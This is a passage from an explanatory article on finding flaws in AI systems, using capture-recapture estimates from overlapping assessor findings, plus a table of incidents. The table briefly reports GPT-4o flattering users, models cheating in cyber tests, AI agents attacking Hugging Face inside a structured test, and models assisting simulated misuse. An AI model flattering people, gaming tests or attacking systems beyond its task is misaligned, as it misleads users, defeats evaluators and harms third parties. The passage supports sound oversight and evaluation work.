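Reporting laws could make the record more complete, depending on how legislators write them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes an American bill, drafted on 13 July, that would require companies to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing. The bill might not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a structured test.

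### Why several searchers find more

Counting past discoveries can't settle who searches best, but the overlap between searchers' findings can help show how much they have all missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. The same comparison of two teams' lists can also expose a weak assessor.

Suppose that one team finds 40 flaws in an AI system, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, then

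total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 that neither has found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130. The estimate is still more informative than either list alone.

If the teams have 24 flaws in common, the estimate falls to

total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

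The teams have now found 46 different flaws, and only about four seem to remain. That estimate is reassuring if they searched independently, but it may be badly wrong if they used the same methods.

To see why, suppose that the system has 100 flaws, but the teams' shared methods can reveal only 50 of them. The first team finds 40 of those 50, or 80%, and the second finds 30, or 60%. The expected overlap is

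50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24

The teams would get the same reassuring result as above with 54 flaws still unfound, because the calculation estimates only the number of flaws their methods can reveal.

A third team with different methods could expose the mistake. Say it finds 20 flaws. If the first two teams had found 46 of 50, about 18 of the 20 should already be on their lists. If they had found 46 of 100, only about nine should be.

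Conversely, the formula will greatly overestimate the total if one team looks only for cyber risks and the other only for biological ones, because their lists will hardly overlap. The teams also have to describe flaws in the same way, or they can't tell which ones match.

In this example, the second team added 18 flaws to the first team's 40 when it searched independently, but only six when it used the first team's methods. Hiring a second assessor with the same training, tools and access as the developer's own staff may therefore achieve less than one would expect for the extra cost. A developer, an outside assessor and a public tester are likely to differ more, because each knows things that the others don't.

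At present, nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for a leading AI system, because developers don't publish complete lists of the flaws they find. A public body could collect the lists in confidence and publish only the number of matches. Until someone does, the evidence on who finds what comes mostly from individual cases such as these:

| Failure | Who noticed first, and how | What earlier checks missed | How long it took |
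|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT repeats training data, 2023 | Outside researchers, with an unusual prompt | Ordinary prompts rarely revealed it | Over seven months after launch |
| GPT-4o flatters users, 2025 | Users, in everyday conversations | OpenAI had no release test for it | Three days from release to the start of withdrawal |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 assist simulated misuse, 2025 | Anthropic, with tests built for its own models | How the models would respond to a rival's tests | Months after release |
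| Models cheat in cyber tests, 2026 | Developers and METR saw it earlier; the UK institute compared five models | Scores alone don't show how a model succeeded | Comparison published in July 2026 |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, with AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI staff saw signs but not their significance | 12 days until OpenAI made the connection |
| Agents use a German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers made it public; OpenAI may have known | Neither August report on the attack revealed it | Three to four months |
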